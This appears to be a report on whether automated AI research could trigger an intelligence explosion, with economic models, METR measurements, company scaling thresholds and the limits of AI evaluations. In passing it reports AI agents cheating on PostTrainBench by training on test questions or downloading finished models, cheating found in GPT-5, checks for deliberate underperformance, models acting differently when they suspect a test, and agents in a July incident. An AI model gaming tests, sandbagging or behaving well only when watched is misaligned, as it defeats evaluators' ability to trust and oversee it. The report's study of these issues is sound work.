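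Giansiracusa also argues that more AI-written code shows that AI is helpful, not that it has made "a great leap". The most developed version of this position is *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They compare AI to electricity, which took decades to transform factories because owners had to redesign the buildings and the work. Better AI methods may arrive quickly, but people then have to turn them into reliable products, and organisations have to change how they operate. Narayanan and Kapoor expect these later steps to limit AI's effects on the world, however fast the research goes.

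Some opponents of new restrictions doubt that greater intelligence would automatically give AI systems power over people, because people can restrict a system's access, monitor it and audit it. They therefore argue that governments should make society more resilient, for instance by strengthening cyber defences, instead of trying to confine advanced AI to a few trusted companies. They say that if only a few companies had it, a failure or abuse at any one of them would do more damage.

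Automated AI research is a hard case for this view. A hospital that wants to use AI must persuade doctors, regulators and insurers, but an AI company can use a new model in its own research immediately. AI has quickly taken on more of the research at Anthropic, and METR has found that progress there has sped up, but faster research does not make hospitals reorganise any faster. Narayanan and Kapoor could therefore be right about most of the economy and wrong about AI laboratories. Slow adoption elsewhere would still be little comfort, because the July agents caused trouble without anyone having to adopt them.

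This disagreement is easier to settle than the one about motives. Later in 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor published a joint statement with some of the forecasters who went on to write Plan A. Both sides agreed that AI able to do everything people can do would not be a normal technology if it arrived and spread within a few years, and that transparency and audits were worthwhile in the meantime. The sceptics will have been wrong if research keeps accelerating inside the companies and the effects soon appear outside them, but their case will be much stronger if the laboratories speed up and little else changes for several years.

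### Rules written too early

Dean Ball, now at OpenAI, takes the danger seriously but opposes safety standards for the time being. In *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part II)*, an early 2026 essay in Hyperdimensional, Ball describes a range of outcomes. At the low end, automated research would produce noticeably better models every month or two, rather than every three or four months as at the time of the essay. At the high end, it would lead to superintelligence within a couple of years at most. Ball considers both possible and something in between most likely.

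Ball admits that the public is relying mainly on faith in the companies, but doubts that officials could write standards that improve on current practice, and thinks trying would probably make safety worse. More capable AI may also make better standards possible, and people should understand the technology better by then.

Many of Ball's allies add that regulation tends to protect the biggest companies. Suppose a licence costs $20 million a year in staff, tests and lawyers. That is 0.04% of revenue for a company with sales of $50 billion, but 40% for one with sales of $50 million. The large company may come to support the rule, and its experts will probably help the regulator write later ones.

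Pauses and bans can entrench leading companies even if compliance costs nothing. MIRI's draft agreement bans new training at the frontier, so a company that already had a leading model would face no new competitors while the agreement lasted, though models that anyone can download would remain available and limit its market power somewhat. Officials who approved training plans in advance could also favour some companies over others. If restrictions delayed a medicine, patients who might have benefited would never know, so they could not complain.

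Narrow rules with revenue thresholds avoid much of this, and the disclosure laws already include such thresholds. But capture remains a risk without rules. The September accord seems to put oversight about as close to the companies as it could be. It covers five companies that compete to build frontier models and a sixth that sells them chips, and the president will consult the industry before choosing who oversees all six.

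Waiting to regulate also has a drawback, which the British scholar David Collingridge described in 1980. When a technology is new, it is easy to change, but its effects are hard to predict. By the time they are clear, too many people depend on the technology to change it easily. Ball's hope that better AI will help people write better rules has another weakness, because AI companies would have to get through the dangerous period safely before anyone could use that help.

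Ball does see merit in California's and New York's disclosure laws, and considers their lack of detailed safety standards partly a strength. Their main flaw, in Ball's view, is that nobody checks whether companies do what they say. Within 24 hours of the release of GPT-5.3-Codex, an advocacy group called the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking California's law, and there was no trusted institution to settle the dispute. Ball compares this to a country where Walmart has to publish its accounts but no auditor checks them.

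Ball's solution is private verification under federal supervision, perhaps without a new law. An insurer could agree to cover some of a company's legal liability only if an independent verifier had confirmed that the company was keeping its safety promises. Ball has a small stake in an AI insurance start-up. He expects the time to be right for such verification within a year or two, but warns that the verifiers could be captured too, or that verification could become a box-ticking exercise. This puts Ball close to supporters of mandatory audits and far from people who want no oversight.

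Others would rely on courts and existing law. Trump told the UN that the Department of Justice would watch AI closely. The threat of lawsuits and prosecution makes companies more careful about ordinary harms, but a company can lose only what it owns, so it has too little reason to avoid a disaster that would cost far more. Criminal law is also poorly suited to incidents like the one in July, because American computer-crime law mostly punishes people who break into computers on purpose, and it is unclear whether anyone intended what OpenAI's agents did.

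The institutional argument matters most for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Their developers cannot recall a model or supervise everyone who uses it, so a licence that required either would in effect ban open-weight models. The administration's 2025 Action Plan encourages these models, partly because start-ups can build on them without depending on one supplier. Critics reply that users can strip out the safeguards, and that nobody could take back a published model that turned out to be good at dangerous kinds of research.

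Defenders of open-weight models usually ask how much a model adds to what people could already do without it. The Commerce Department's telecommunications agency took that approach in 2024. It found too little evidence to justify restrictions, but advised the government to keep collecting evidence and be ready to act if the evidence changed.

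## Would automated research speed up AI progress sharply?

Waiting for better evidence makes sense only if there will be time to act on it. If AI keeps improving steadily, legislatures can pass a rule, see how it works and correct it, as they do for other industries. But if automated research compresses years of progress into months, governments will have to rely on the powers they already have. People who expect steady progress can reasonably support disclosure laws or no new laws, while those who expect a sharp acceleration have reason to want either a way to slow development prepared in advance or a halt now.

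Nobody has yet run a fully automated AI laboratory, so predictions on both sides about whether automated research would speed up AI progress sharply rest on economic models and early measurements of the effects of partial automation.

### When progress feeds on itself

Most forecasts start from a model that economists use to study innovation. Let A be the efficiency of AI software, meaning how much AI work a fixed number of chips can do, and let L be the amount of research labour. Economists then assume, leaving out a constant, that:

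growth rate of A = A^(−β) × L^λ

The exponent β measures how quickly good ideas run out. If β is 0.5, the same researchers make half as much percentage progress per year once A has quadrupled. The exponent λ measures how much extra researchers help. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If λ is lower, the gain is smaller because researchers partly duplicate one another's work.

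While people do the research, L grows only when companies hire. Once AI does all of it, L grows in step with A, because software that is twice as efficient lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers. Putting A in place of L gives:

growth rate of A = A^(λ − β)

Economists usually compare λ and β using the ratio r = λ/β, which they call the returns to research effort. If r is above 1, progress keeps speeding up because every improvement raises the growth rate, and if r is below 1, progress slows down.

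The following invented figures show how much small differences matter. In each case β is 0.5 and the first doubling of A takes six months. Ten doublings make the software about a thousand times as efficient.

| λ | r | Length of each doubling | Time for ten doublings | Length of the eleventh |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 1.5 | 0.84 times the last one | About 2 years 7 months | About 1 month |
| 0.5 | 1 | The same as the last one | 5 years | 6 months |
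| 0.4 | 0.8 | 1.07 times the last one | About 7 years | 12 months |

A low r is only partly reassuring, because r does not determine how fast progress starts. If a company went from thousands of human researchers to the equivalent of millions, L would jump almost at once, and progress could then be very fast for a while even if r were 0.8.

### How good are the estimates of r?

The main estimates come from a 2025 paper by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, who studied three areas of AI research and measured labour by the number of people publishing papers in each. Chan and colleagues report that Ho and Whitfill's central estimates of r fall between 1.2 and 1.9, which would mean acceleration in all three areas.

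Chan and colleagues estimate that, after full automation, each doubling would take about 76% as long as the last, based on an average λ of 1.40 and β of 1.01 across the three areas. If the first doubling took 4.5 months, a recent estimate for training efficiency, AI would be progressing ten times faster than today after about 17 months. This assumes that nothing else slows progress.

But the estimates are very uncertain. Their 90% intervals are 0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71 and 1.07 to 3.21. Only the third lies entirely above 1, and the other two each include both of the invented cases, 1.5 and 0.8.

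The average λ of 1.40 is also suspicious, because it means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the pace of progress. Economists normally assume that extra researchers get in each other's way. The high value is likely because companies were also adding compute very quickly in those years, and some of the effect of that compute was attributed to researchers. Chan and colleagues warn that this would make r too high. If λ were 1 and β stayed the same, r would be 0.99, just below the threshold, though a fresh estimate would probably change β too.

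Other flaws could push r up or down:

- The estimates mostly leave out improvements made after a model's initial training, and better tools for using it. Including them could raise r.
- A smarter AI researcher may be worth more than many mediocre ones, which would also raise r.
- The estimates measure how efficiently companies train models. The number of AI researchers depends more directly on how efficiently they run them, and r could be different for that.
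- Counting authors misses people in neighbouring fields whose work contributed.

Economists have also tested such models mainly on growth of a few percent a year, which is a poor guide to software that doubles every few months. These estimates make sharp acceleration plausible but are too rough to show it is likely.

### Could AI researchers run out of compute?

The simple model also leaves out researchers' need for chips to test their ideas. Suppose a laboratory has enough chips to run ten experiments a year near the size of its best model. A thousand extra AI researchers might choose and design those ten so well that the laboratory learned far more from them, or they might spend most of their time waiting for the same ten results.

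Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute in AI research. It is above 1 if one can easily replace the other and below 1 if each is of little use without the other. At zero, adding researchers does not speed up progress unless they can also run more experiments.

In their model, if the result is above 1, the condition for an explosion is still that r exceeds 1. A result below 1 makes an explosion from software alone very unlikely, because it would require ideas to become easier to find as AI improved. If they did, human researchers could have started an explosion without AI's help.

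Whitfill and Wu looked at how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek divided their spending between 2014 and 2024, as chips became much cheaper relative to salaries. They got two contradictory answers:

- When they counted raw compute, the elasticity was 2.58, so labour could easily replace compute.
- When they counted experiments near the size of the company's largest models, it was −0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

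The answers differ because frontier models grew so much. Although each unit of compute became cheaper, frontier experiments became more expensive, even compared with salaries.

It is hard to say which answer is better. If raw compute were the right measure, accounting for the size of frontier models should not have changed the result, but it did. But the data behind the second answer are weaker. Companies do not publish how much compute they use for research, so Whitfill and Wu assumed it was always a third of the companies' training compute, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. This amounts to assuming that the number of frontier experiments never changed. They also had only 27 observations, one for each company in each year.

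More efficient software alone would not remove this bottleneck, because it would equally increase the work that can be done with the chips used for experiments and those used for the next big model. But researchers can already predict some large-scale results from very small experiments. If AI became better than people at making these predictions, it would need fewer large experiments.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) lists running experiments, running automated researchers and training new models as separate needs for chips, any of which could hold up progress. A company with more automated researchers than it can supply with experiments could shift chips to experiments, but it would still have the same number of chips in total.

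Tom Davidson of Forethought argues that Anthropic has already roughly doubled its pace, mostly through extra AI labour, without running short of compute. He concludes in *Updates from METR report* (2026) that this rules out very strong bottlenecks, but not ones that appear later. For instance, some of the best new methods may work only on ever larger models, so progress could slow if training runs stopped growing. Anthropic's experience is also an imperfect test because AI companies have kept adding chips, whereas the r model holds the number of chips fixed.

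### Data, hard tasks and slow training runs

Training data could run short too. Chan and colleagues cite a projection that the supply of text on the internet will grow too slowly to support even today's pace of progress after 2028. But in mathematics and programming, models can now generate their own attempts and learn from the ones that succeed. This approach suits much of AI research, where an agent can change some code and measure whether it runs faster, better than it suits biology, where experiments take time and give noisy results. AI could therefore improve very quickly at building AI but more slowly at medicine.

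Some research tasks may also be hard to automate. If people still had to do a tenth of the work at their current speed, the whole project would go only ten times as fast, even if AI did the rest instantly. Any further speedup would depend on how quickly that tenth shrinks. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) separates two effects of better AI: more research from each chip, and fewer tasks that only people can do. Getting more research from each chip helps little if the AI researchers are all waiting for a person, so an intelligence explosion would probably depend on both effects. Nobody has good data on how large either effect is.

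Judgement is the task most likely to stay hard for AI. METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

Finally, each round of improvement takes time, which Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, calls the generation time. In the simple model, improvements take effect continuously, so when r is above 1, progress becomes infinite on a fixed date. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) shows that if improvements come in separate steps, this can happen only if the steps keep getting shorter, with no lower limit on their length.

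Ord illustrates this with an old thought experiment about AI that designs faster chips. The first doubling of speed takes two years. The researchers, who run on the chips, now think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, then six months, then three. After four years there have been infinitely many doublings. But if no doubling can take less than a month, there can be only a limited number in any period, however large each improvement is. (Ord uses the letter r for 1 + λ − β instead of λ/β, but both quantities pass 1 at the same point.)

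For now, the length of training runs limits how short a round can be. Companies can avoid some of the wait by repeatedly improving a model they have already trained, and by training more efficiently, but no one knows how far this can go. Ord thinks an explosion might go through several phases:

1. AI progresses at a steady rate set by human researchers.
2. AI takes over more of the work and shortens each round, so the growth rate climbs.
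3. The rounds cannot get much shorter, and progress settles at a new, much faster rate.
4. AI approaches some limit, perhaps of chips or data, and progress levels off.

Ord's argument makes infinite progress much less plausible, but few researchers expected that. The new steady rate of progress in the third phase could still be far too fast for lawmakers to keep up with.

### What has happened so far

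The best direct evidence of acceleration comes from Anthropic, which METR's staff examined for 11 weeks between August and October 2026, with access to internal data and about 15 interviews. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that Anthropic's version of an index combining many benchmarks has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the 19 months before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

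METR guesses that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration. If so, AI alone would have raised the pace to roughly 1.7 times its previous level. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the change, and that it found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

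This estimate warrants caution because it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 with other choices of method, and it fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. The drop occurred either because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models, or because Anthropic really has sped up more than others.

Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic's redactions also cover the analysis of bottlenecks, so the public cannot check that part of the argument. METR says that much of the redacted evidence has several plausible interpretations.

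METR also tracks time horizons, the length of task that models complete half the time. Chan and colleagues report that these have doubled about every three months since 2024. If the trend continued, AI systems could complete tasks that take a person several months by mid-2028. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) concluded in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research were still improving fast and becoming harder to measure.

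Time horizons that double every three months are growing very fast, but at a steady rate, so they are not evidence of an explosion. The rate did rise in 2024, from a doubling about every seven months. But AI wrote very little of the companies' code then, so automated research can hardly have caused the change. A more likely cause is reinforcement learning, which works best on tasks with checkable answers.

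Ord adds that a time horizon partly measures reliability. It could become infinite because models stopped making mistakes on the kinds of task tested, even if they still lacked creativity.

Epoch AI's own benchmarking gives the most sceptical reading. IFP reports that as of August 2026 it showed no recent speed-up in AI capabilities.

| Measurement | What it covers | Result | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
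| METR's assessment, Anthropic only | Released and internal models | 1.9 times the earlier pace | One company, mostly tasks with clear answers |
| METR's assessment, all developers | Models from Anthropic and its rivals | 1.4 times the earlier pace | Companies may tune their models to benchmarks |
| METR's time horizons, as reported by Chan and colleagues | Public models on mostly software tasks | Doubling about every three months since 2024 | Measures judgement poorly |
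| Epoch AI's benchmarks, as reported by IFP | Models available to outside testers, up to August 2026 | No recent speed-up | Probably misses internal models |

These results can be reconciled. Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic's public models alone can suggest that the rate of progress was unchanged apart from one sudden jump with the release of Mythos. The faster trend becomes clear only when the unreleased models are included. If this is right, outsiders would be among the last to notice an acceleration.

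Anthropic has therefore probably sped up, and AI is probably the main reason. A doubled pace could still be a one-time gain from good coding tools. A feedback loop would require the pace to keep rising as the AI improved, and a single year of data cannot show that. Chan and colleagues agree that productivity gains have not yet reached the level needed for an explosion, though they think newer systems are getting close.

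### Why researchers disagree

*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports on interviews with 25 researchers in August and September 2025. Seven worked at frontier companies, four used to, nine were academics, and the rest came from other companies and nonprofits. Twenty named automated AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI, and only two clearly dismissed the idea that AI could recursively improve itself. But 16 interviews included technical doubts about explosive growth. Compute came up as a possible limit in 11 interviews and data in five.

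Researchers at the frontier companies mostly saw a clear path to automation, while academics more often saw major obstacles. People at the companies said they had watched earlier objections turn out to be wrong. Academics pointed to decades of broken promises in AI and to the companies' need to impress investors. One participant said that an academic who raised the subject risked being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot".

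The reasons participants gave are more useful than the study's numbers. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, most of whom did not take part. They found some participants by searching for papers on intelligence explosions and others through personal contacts, including a training programme in AI safety, so people who already took the idea seriously were probably more likely to be included. The interviews also took place before most of the automation that METR measured.

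METR's assessment has since surprised some well-informed people. Mowshowitz reports that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Davidson now expects full automation much sooner, but has only moderately raised the odds that an explosion would follow. These are separate predictions, because a company could automate all its research by 2028 and see progress that was fast but not explosive.

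Forecasts of when AI research could be fully automated vary widely. Mowshowitz quotes an extrapolation of Anthropic's internal data that comes close to full automation by the end of 2027. IFP cites a simple METR model in which AI can do more than 99% of AI research tasks by 2032. The researchers Field and colleagues interviewed also disagreed about timing. If full automation could come as early as the end of 2027, governments have good reason to make inexpensive preparations now. Whether that possibility also justifies stopping frontier development depends on how much would be lost by stopping.

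### Measurements that would narrow the disagreement

More staff surveys would not help much. In its May review, METR criticised the small sample and framing of Anthropic's survey, and noted that people struggle to judge how much AI speeds up their own work.

Experiments would be more informative, and Ho and Whitfill have called for them. A company could give randomly chosen research teams twice as many AI agents but the same number of chips for experiments, then compare how quickly they and the other teams find improvements. If the extra agents made little difference, compute would already be a bottleneck. The company could then vary the number of chips as well, to see how far each input can replace the other.

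Several figures that companies could report would also help:

- how much compute they use for experiments each year, which would replace Whitfill and Wu's assumption of one third
- how often results from small experiments hold up in the largest models
- how efficiently they can run a model of a given ability, as well as how efficiently they can train it
- the generation time for initial training and for reinforcement learning, which Ord suggests governments could require companies to report
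- which research tasks people still do, and how long these hold up the rest

An outside evaluator would need to track these figures for internal models over several generations. The strongest sign of an explosion would be a pace that kept rising while the number of chips stayed roughly constant. If instead the pace levelled off as companies added more AI researchers, the sceptics would have a much better case.

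Ord shows that returns measured over a limited period cannot prove whether an explosion will happen, because the returns may change later. If r is close to 1, small measurement errors could also reverse the forecast. A government that waited for proof would probably wait too long, so it would do better to base its decisions on the pace it can observe. Even if research became ten times faster and then never accelerated again, it would produce a decade of progress at the earlier pace every year.

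## Can tests show the danger in time?

Any rule that takes effect at a certain pace or level of ability needs someone to measure that pace or ability. The measurement has to be early enough to act on, roughly right, and hard for a company or a rival government to dispute. When Anthropic declared in November 2026 that it had met its own threshold for automated research, it relied on a forecast rather than a test score.

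### How researchers test AI at AI research

Most tests give a model the same task as a human expert and compare the results. METR's RE-Bench, from November 2024, was an early example. It had seven tasks, such as making a program run faster on an AI chip. For comparison, 61 experts made 71 attempts of eight hours each. With two hours per task, the best AI agents scored about four times as high as the experts. With eight hours the experts were slightly ahead, and with 32 hours, spread over several attempts, they scored twice as high as the agents. The agents made quick gains and then got stuck, while the experts kept improving.

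Those results are long out of date, and RE-Bench now matters mainly as one of the task sets used to calculate METR's time horizons. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, calculated the first time horizons by timing experts on RE-Bench, a larger collection called HCAST and 66 shorter tasks. Most of the original tasks took people eight hours or less, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), so they soon became too easy for models. In November METR added much longer tasks and some open-ended ones. Kinniment and colleagues found that public models now have time horizons of up to 27 hours on new tasks with checkable answers, and that the time horizon doubles about every 3.6 months.

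A time horizon gives little information about work that nobody can score automatically. It is also the task length at which a model fails half the time. That failure rate may be fine if a failure is obvious and does little harm, but not if it ruins a three-month training run.

*PostTrainBench*, which Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues published in early 2026, comes closer to the real job. Post-training turns a model that only predicts text into one that follows instructions and solves problems. In the test, an agent gets a small model, one AI chip and ten hours to raise the model's score on a given exam. The best agent averaged 23%, compared with 51% for the versions that the models' developers had post-trained. On an exam about using software tools, one agent's model beat the developer's version by 89% to 67%. Some agents cheated, for example by training on the exam questions or downloading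 a finished model. Today's agents would probably score much higher, but the test leaves out the difficulties of training very large models, and real researchers rarely have a single exam score to maximise.

Anthropic's training-speed test covers a narrower skill, because Anthropic fixes the goal and the checks in advance and the model only has to find faster code. Its models went from about a 3-fold to a 52-fold speedup in a year, and this trend is informative because the test stays the same. The score also has a ceiling, since no program can run faster than the chip allows.

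Anthropic also measures how often Claude succeeds on real work from the company's engineers. It put the success rate on the most open-ended tasks at 76% in May 2026, up 50 percentage points from six months earlier. This measure is closer to what a regulator would want to know, but another copy of Claude judges whether each session succeeded, and staff may hand over different tasks as the models improve.

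### What the companies have promised to do

Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the company meets the threshold for automated AI research if it has a model that could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. It also meets the threshold if the rate of progress doubles, provided that automation plausibly explains much of the increase and the trend seems likely to bring even greater acceleration.

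"Doubled" means that AI advances as much in one year as it otherwise would in two. Suppose that in a normal year a company trains with three times as much compute and its methods become three times as efficient. Together these give a 9-fold gain, so two normal years give an 81-fold gain (9 × 9). A company that achieved that in one year would have doubled its rate of progress. Doubling researchers' productivity would not be enough by itself, because twice the research output may not bring twice the progress.

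OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework have thresholds for the same risk. The table uses the April 2025 version of OpenAI's framework and the September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's.

| | Trigger | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | AI could replace all research staff, or the company observes or expects a doubled rate of progress because of automation | Security research, full logging of AI development, alignment tests, better testing of safeguards, published risk reports with outside review |
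| OpenAI, "High" | AI helps as much as giving every researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 | Stronger security |
| OpenAI, "Critical" | A superhuman research agent, or a new generation of model in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months | Halt further development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards |
| Google DeepMind, "acceleration" | Use of AI has made AI progress substantially faster than in the past | Stronger security, and a written safety argument before release or large-scale internal use |
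| Google DeepMind, "automation" | AI could do all the work of any Google team that improves AI, at a similar cost | The same, with still stronger security |

Only OpenAI's upper threshold leads to a halt, and reaching it takes either a superhuman research agent or a fivefold speed-up. The three companies could also draw different conclusions from the same acceleration. If automation doubled a company's progress without producing a superhuman agent, that would meet Anthropic's threshold but not OpenAI's upper one, and Google DeepMind would have to decide whether a doubling was "substantial".

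Anthropic promises to delay development only if it has a model past the threshold, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. With several companies near the frontier, that second condition would be very hard to meet. Anthropic's more demanding recommendations are for the industry as a whole, and it writes that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

### How Anthropic declared its threshold met

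Anthropic had trouble with its threshold all year. An older version of its policy required a detailed case about the dangers of misaligned models once a model crossed the threshold. In February, Anthropic (2026) determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed it, but admitted that ruling this out was getting harder and that the assessments were "more subjective than we would like". Two weeks later, it rewrote the whole policy. METR reviewed the February risk report and did not think Anthropic had adequately supported its conclusion that the risk from automated research was very low.

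*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the document of that name, notes that by August the best task-based tests had saturated, meaning that the models scored too well for the tests to tell them apart. Anthropic still rated the risk as low, but with less confidence. It judged from other indicators that progress had sped up by less than a factor of two.

METR's staff saw the unredacted report and disagreed about how close the models were to the threshold. Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026) reports that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the private figures. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk was low, but found it plausible that Anthropic's models of 15 July had already crossed the threshold. Most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards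 thinking they had not.

The declaration itself came in the documents for Anthropic's stock market listing, which Zinner compares version by version:

- **26 October:** Anthropic warned investors that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards.
- **2 November:** it added that this had already happened to it in the past, and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.
- **10 November:** it announced that it had met the threshold, on the basis of its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, "rather than on what we have observed from current models".

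The day before the last of these, Anthropic had published a safety document for its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2. Anthropic did not think the model met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain", and the model did not seem close to replacing the company's researchers. The two statements are compatible because the policy counts doublings that Anthropic expects as well as those it observes.

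Allowing for expectations is sensible because a company that waits for proof will act late, since a benchmark can show faster progress only after the research behind it is finished. But outsiders can't check a forecast the way they can check a score. The filing does not name the future models or state how much acceleration Anthropic expects from them, or when. METR lists forecasts for future models among the material that Anthropic's redactions kept it from sharing.

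It is also hard to know how much the setting influenced the decision. Companies that sell shares to the public have legal reasons to disclose every serious risk, so Anthropic's lawyers may have preferred to declare the threshold met too early rather than too late. Zinner found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page.

Much of the planned response was already under way. Anthropic had launched its ambitious security projects by April. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that it finished another item on 6 October, an automated system for finding ways around the safeguards against biological weapons. The system is meant to compete with the hundreds of people Anthropic pays to do the same work. After the declaration, the company was still "evaluating the implications" and promised further reports. On 2 December its website still listed the July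 version of the policy as current (Anthropic, 2026).

The policy requires outside review when a risk report covers models past the threshold and leaves out important information. This requirement should now apply in some cases, but Anthropic could argue that it does not yet, because the company has said that the trend meets the threshold, not that any particular model does.

On 30 November, Anthropic delayed its latest frontier model by six weeks to develop new protections. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, reports that Amodei might extend the delay "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January". The planned response to the threshold did not call for a delay, though the policy lets the company pause whenever it sees fit. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models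 to improve safety*, reports that the delay covers general release. Delaying a release does not in itself stop a company's own researchers from using the model, and their use drives the feedback loop.

This is a poor precedent for a trigger that rivals would have to trust. METR thought the threshold might have been crossed by July. Cotra (2026), a METR employee who had not worked on the assessment, read the published version and concluded on 6 November, in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, that it had already been crossed. Anthropic announced the crossing four days later, basing its announcement on models still to come. If the threshold had obliged the company to slow down, its lawyers and the regulator's could have spent more than four months arguing over when between July and November it was crossed.

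### Why a test can miss the danger

Tests become less precise as they near saturation, even while they are still useful. SWE-bench, which asks models to fix real software faults, went from scores in the low single digits to saturation in two years. CORE-Bench, which asks them to reproduce published research, took 15 months. In March, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) described METR's time-horizon test as nearly saturated. The test's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. At one doubling every 3.6 months, that interval spans about 13 months of progress.

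METR's longer tasks should help, but they are expensive. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that having two specialists attempt each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take at least 3,200 hours and could easily cost over a million dollars. As time horizons double, the length and cost of the tasks double too.

Testers can also fail to draw out a model's full abilities, a problem known as weak elicitation. In 2024 Anthropic admitted that some of its tests had left out basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or try several times and keep the best answer. These techniques make a big difference. If a model succeeds in 30% of its attempts, at least one of ten independent attempts will succeed 97% of the time, and a program that can recognise a correct answer can then pick it out. A tester who allowed only one attempt would therefore underestimate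 what researchers with enough compute could get from the model.

Tests can also overstate how much a model helps in practice. In a 2025 trial by METR, experienced programmers took 19% longer with AI tools, although they believed the tools had made them faster. AI has improved far too much since then for the figure to hold, but the gap between impression and measurement is a reason for caution in relying on either. Chan and colleagues report that GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks that experienced staff can finish in hours or days. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found faster progress on three measures, concentrated in programming and mathematics, and cautions that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are harder to check.

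Models may also behave differently when they notice a test. Recent models sometimes remark, while working through a task, that it may be a test, though this doesn't show that they act on the suspicion. A model that behaved well only when observed would get the same result as one that always behaved well, so good behaviour in such a test is now weaker evidence than it used to be. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that this awareness may be more common than the company believes.

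Tests of ability are less vulnerable to deception, because a model would have to hide what it can do, and evaluators check for this. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), METR had an AI system review GPT-5's reasoning when it tested the model. The review helped METR conclude that GPT-5 was probably not underperforming on purpose, though it also found many cases of cheating. This check depends on models continuing to reason in a form that others can read.

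Finally, a good test may come too late, because companies use models internally before they release them. In August, Anthropic disclosed an unreleased model, "Model 2", that was more capable than Claude Mythos 5, the strongest it had released (SiliconANGLE, *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns*, 2026). Anthropic reviews models before deploying them internally, but it has 30 days to publish an analysis of a riskier internal model, counted from the day it determines that the model is riskier rather than the day staff start using it.

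### How far AI moves between tests

If ability doubles every *d* months, it grows by a factor of 2^(*t*/*d*) in *t* months. Anthropic publishes its risk reports every three to six months. With a doubling time of 3.6 months, ability would grow by a factor of 2^(6/3.6), or about 3.2, between reports six months apart.

Suppose a company finishes a review when its best model has a time horizon of 27 hours, a little over three working days. If the trend holds, the time horizon will be about 86 hours by the next review, or more than two working weeks. The reports may describe the company as it was up to 30 days before publication, which could extend the gap to seven months, enough time for the horizon to grow 3.8-fold at the same rate.

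The table shows how the gap depends on the pace. Seven months was roughly the doubling time before 2024, and the last row shows the gap if today's pace doubled.

| Doubling time | Growth in one month | In three months | In six months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 1.1-fold | 1.3-fold | 1.8-fold |
| 3.6 months | 1.2-fold | 1.8-fold | 3.2-fold |
| 1.8 months | 1.5-fold | 3.2-fold | 10-fold |

A review every six months was reasonable at the old pace. At today's pace, a company would need one about every three months to keep the same level of control, or about every six weeks if the pace doubled again.

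These figures measure the length of tasks a model can handle, and danger need not grow in proportion. If that length triples, the danger could rise very little, or it could jump because the model can now run a whole project without help.

Independent checks take even longer. METR published its review of the 15 July models on 5 November, almost four months later, and the trend implied slightly more than one doubling in that time. The review took that long because METR had to examine a great deal of confidential data and Anthropic had to decide what to redact.

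### Getting an earlier reading

One remedy is for developers to test continuously, running automated tests on every important version of a model, including those still in training. Evaluators working inside the company could see the results the same day. If results came monthly, ability would grow only about 1.2-fold from one set to the next.

However, testing quickly takes staff time away from testing carefully. In 2024 Anthropic finished a round of tests three days after its three-month deadline, then extended the interval to six months, partly to avoid rushed, low-quality attempts to draw out a model's full abilities. Tests that can run every day are scored automatically, but models soon reach the top scores on them, and they don't measure judgement. Continuous testing is therefore useful for noticing sudden jumps in ability, but poorly suited to deciding whether AI can direct research.

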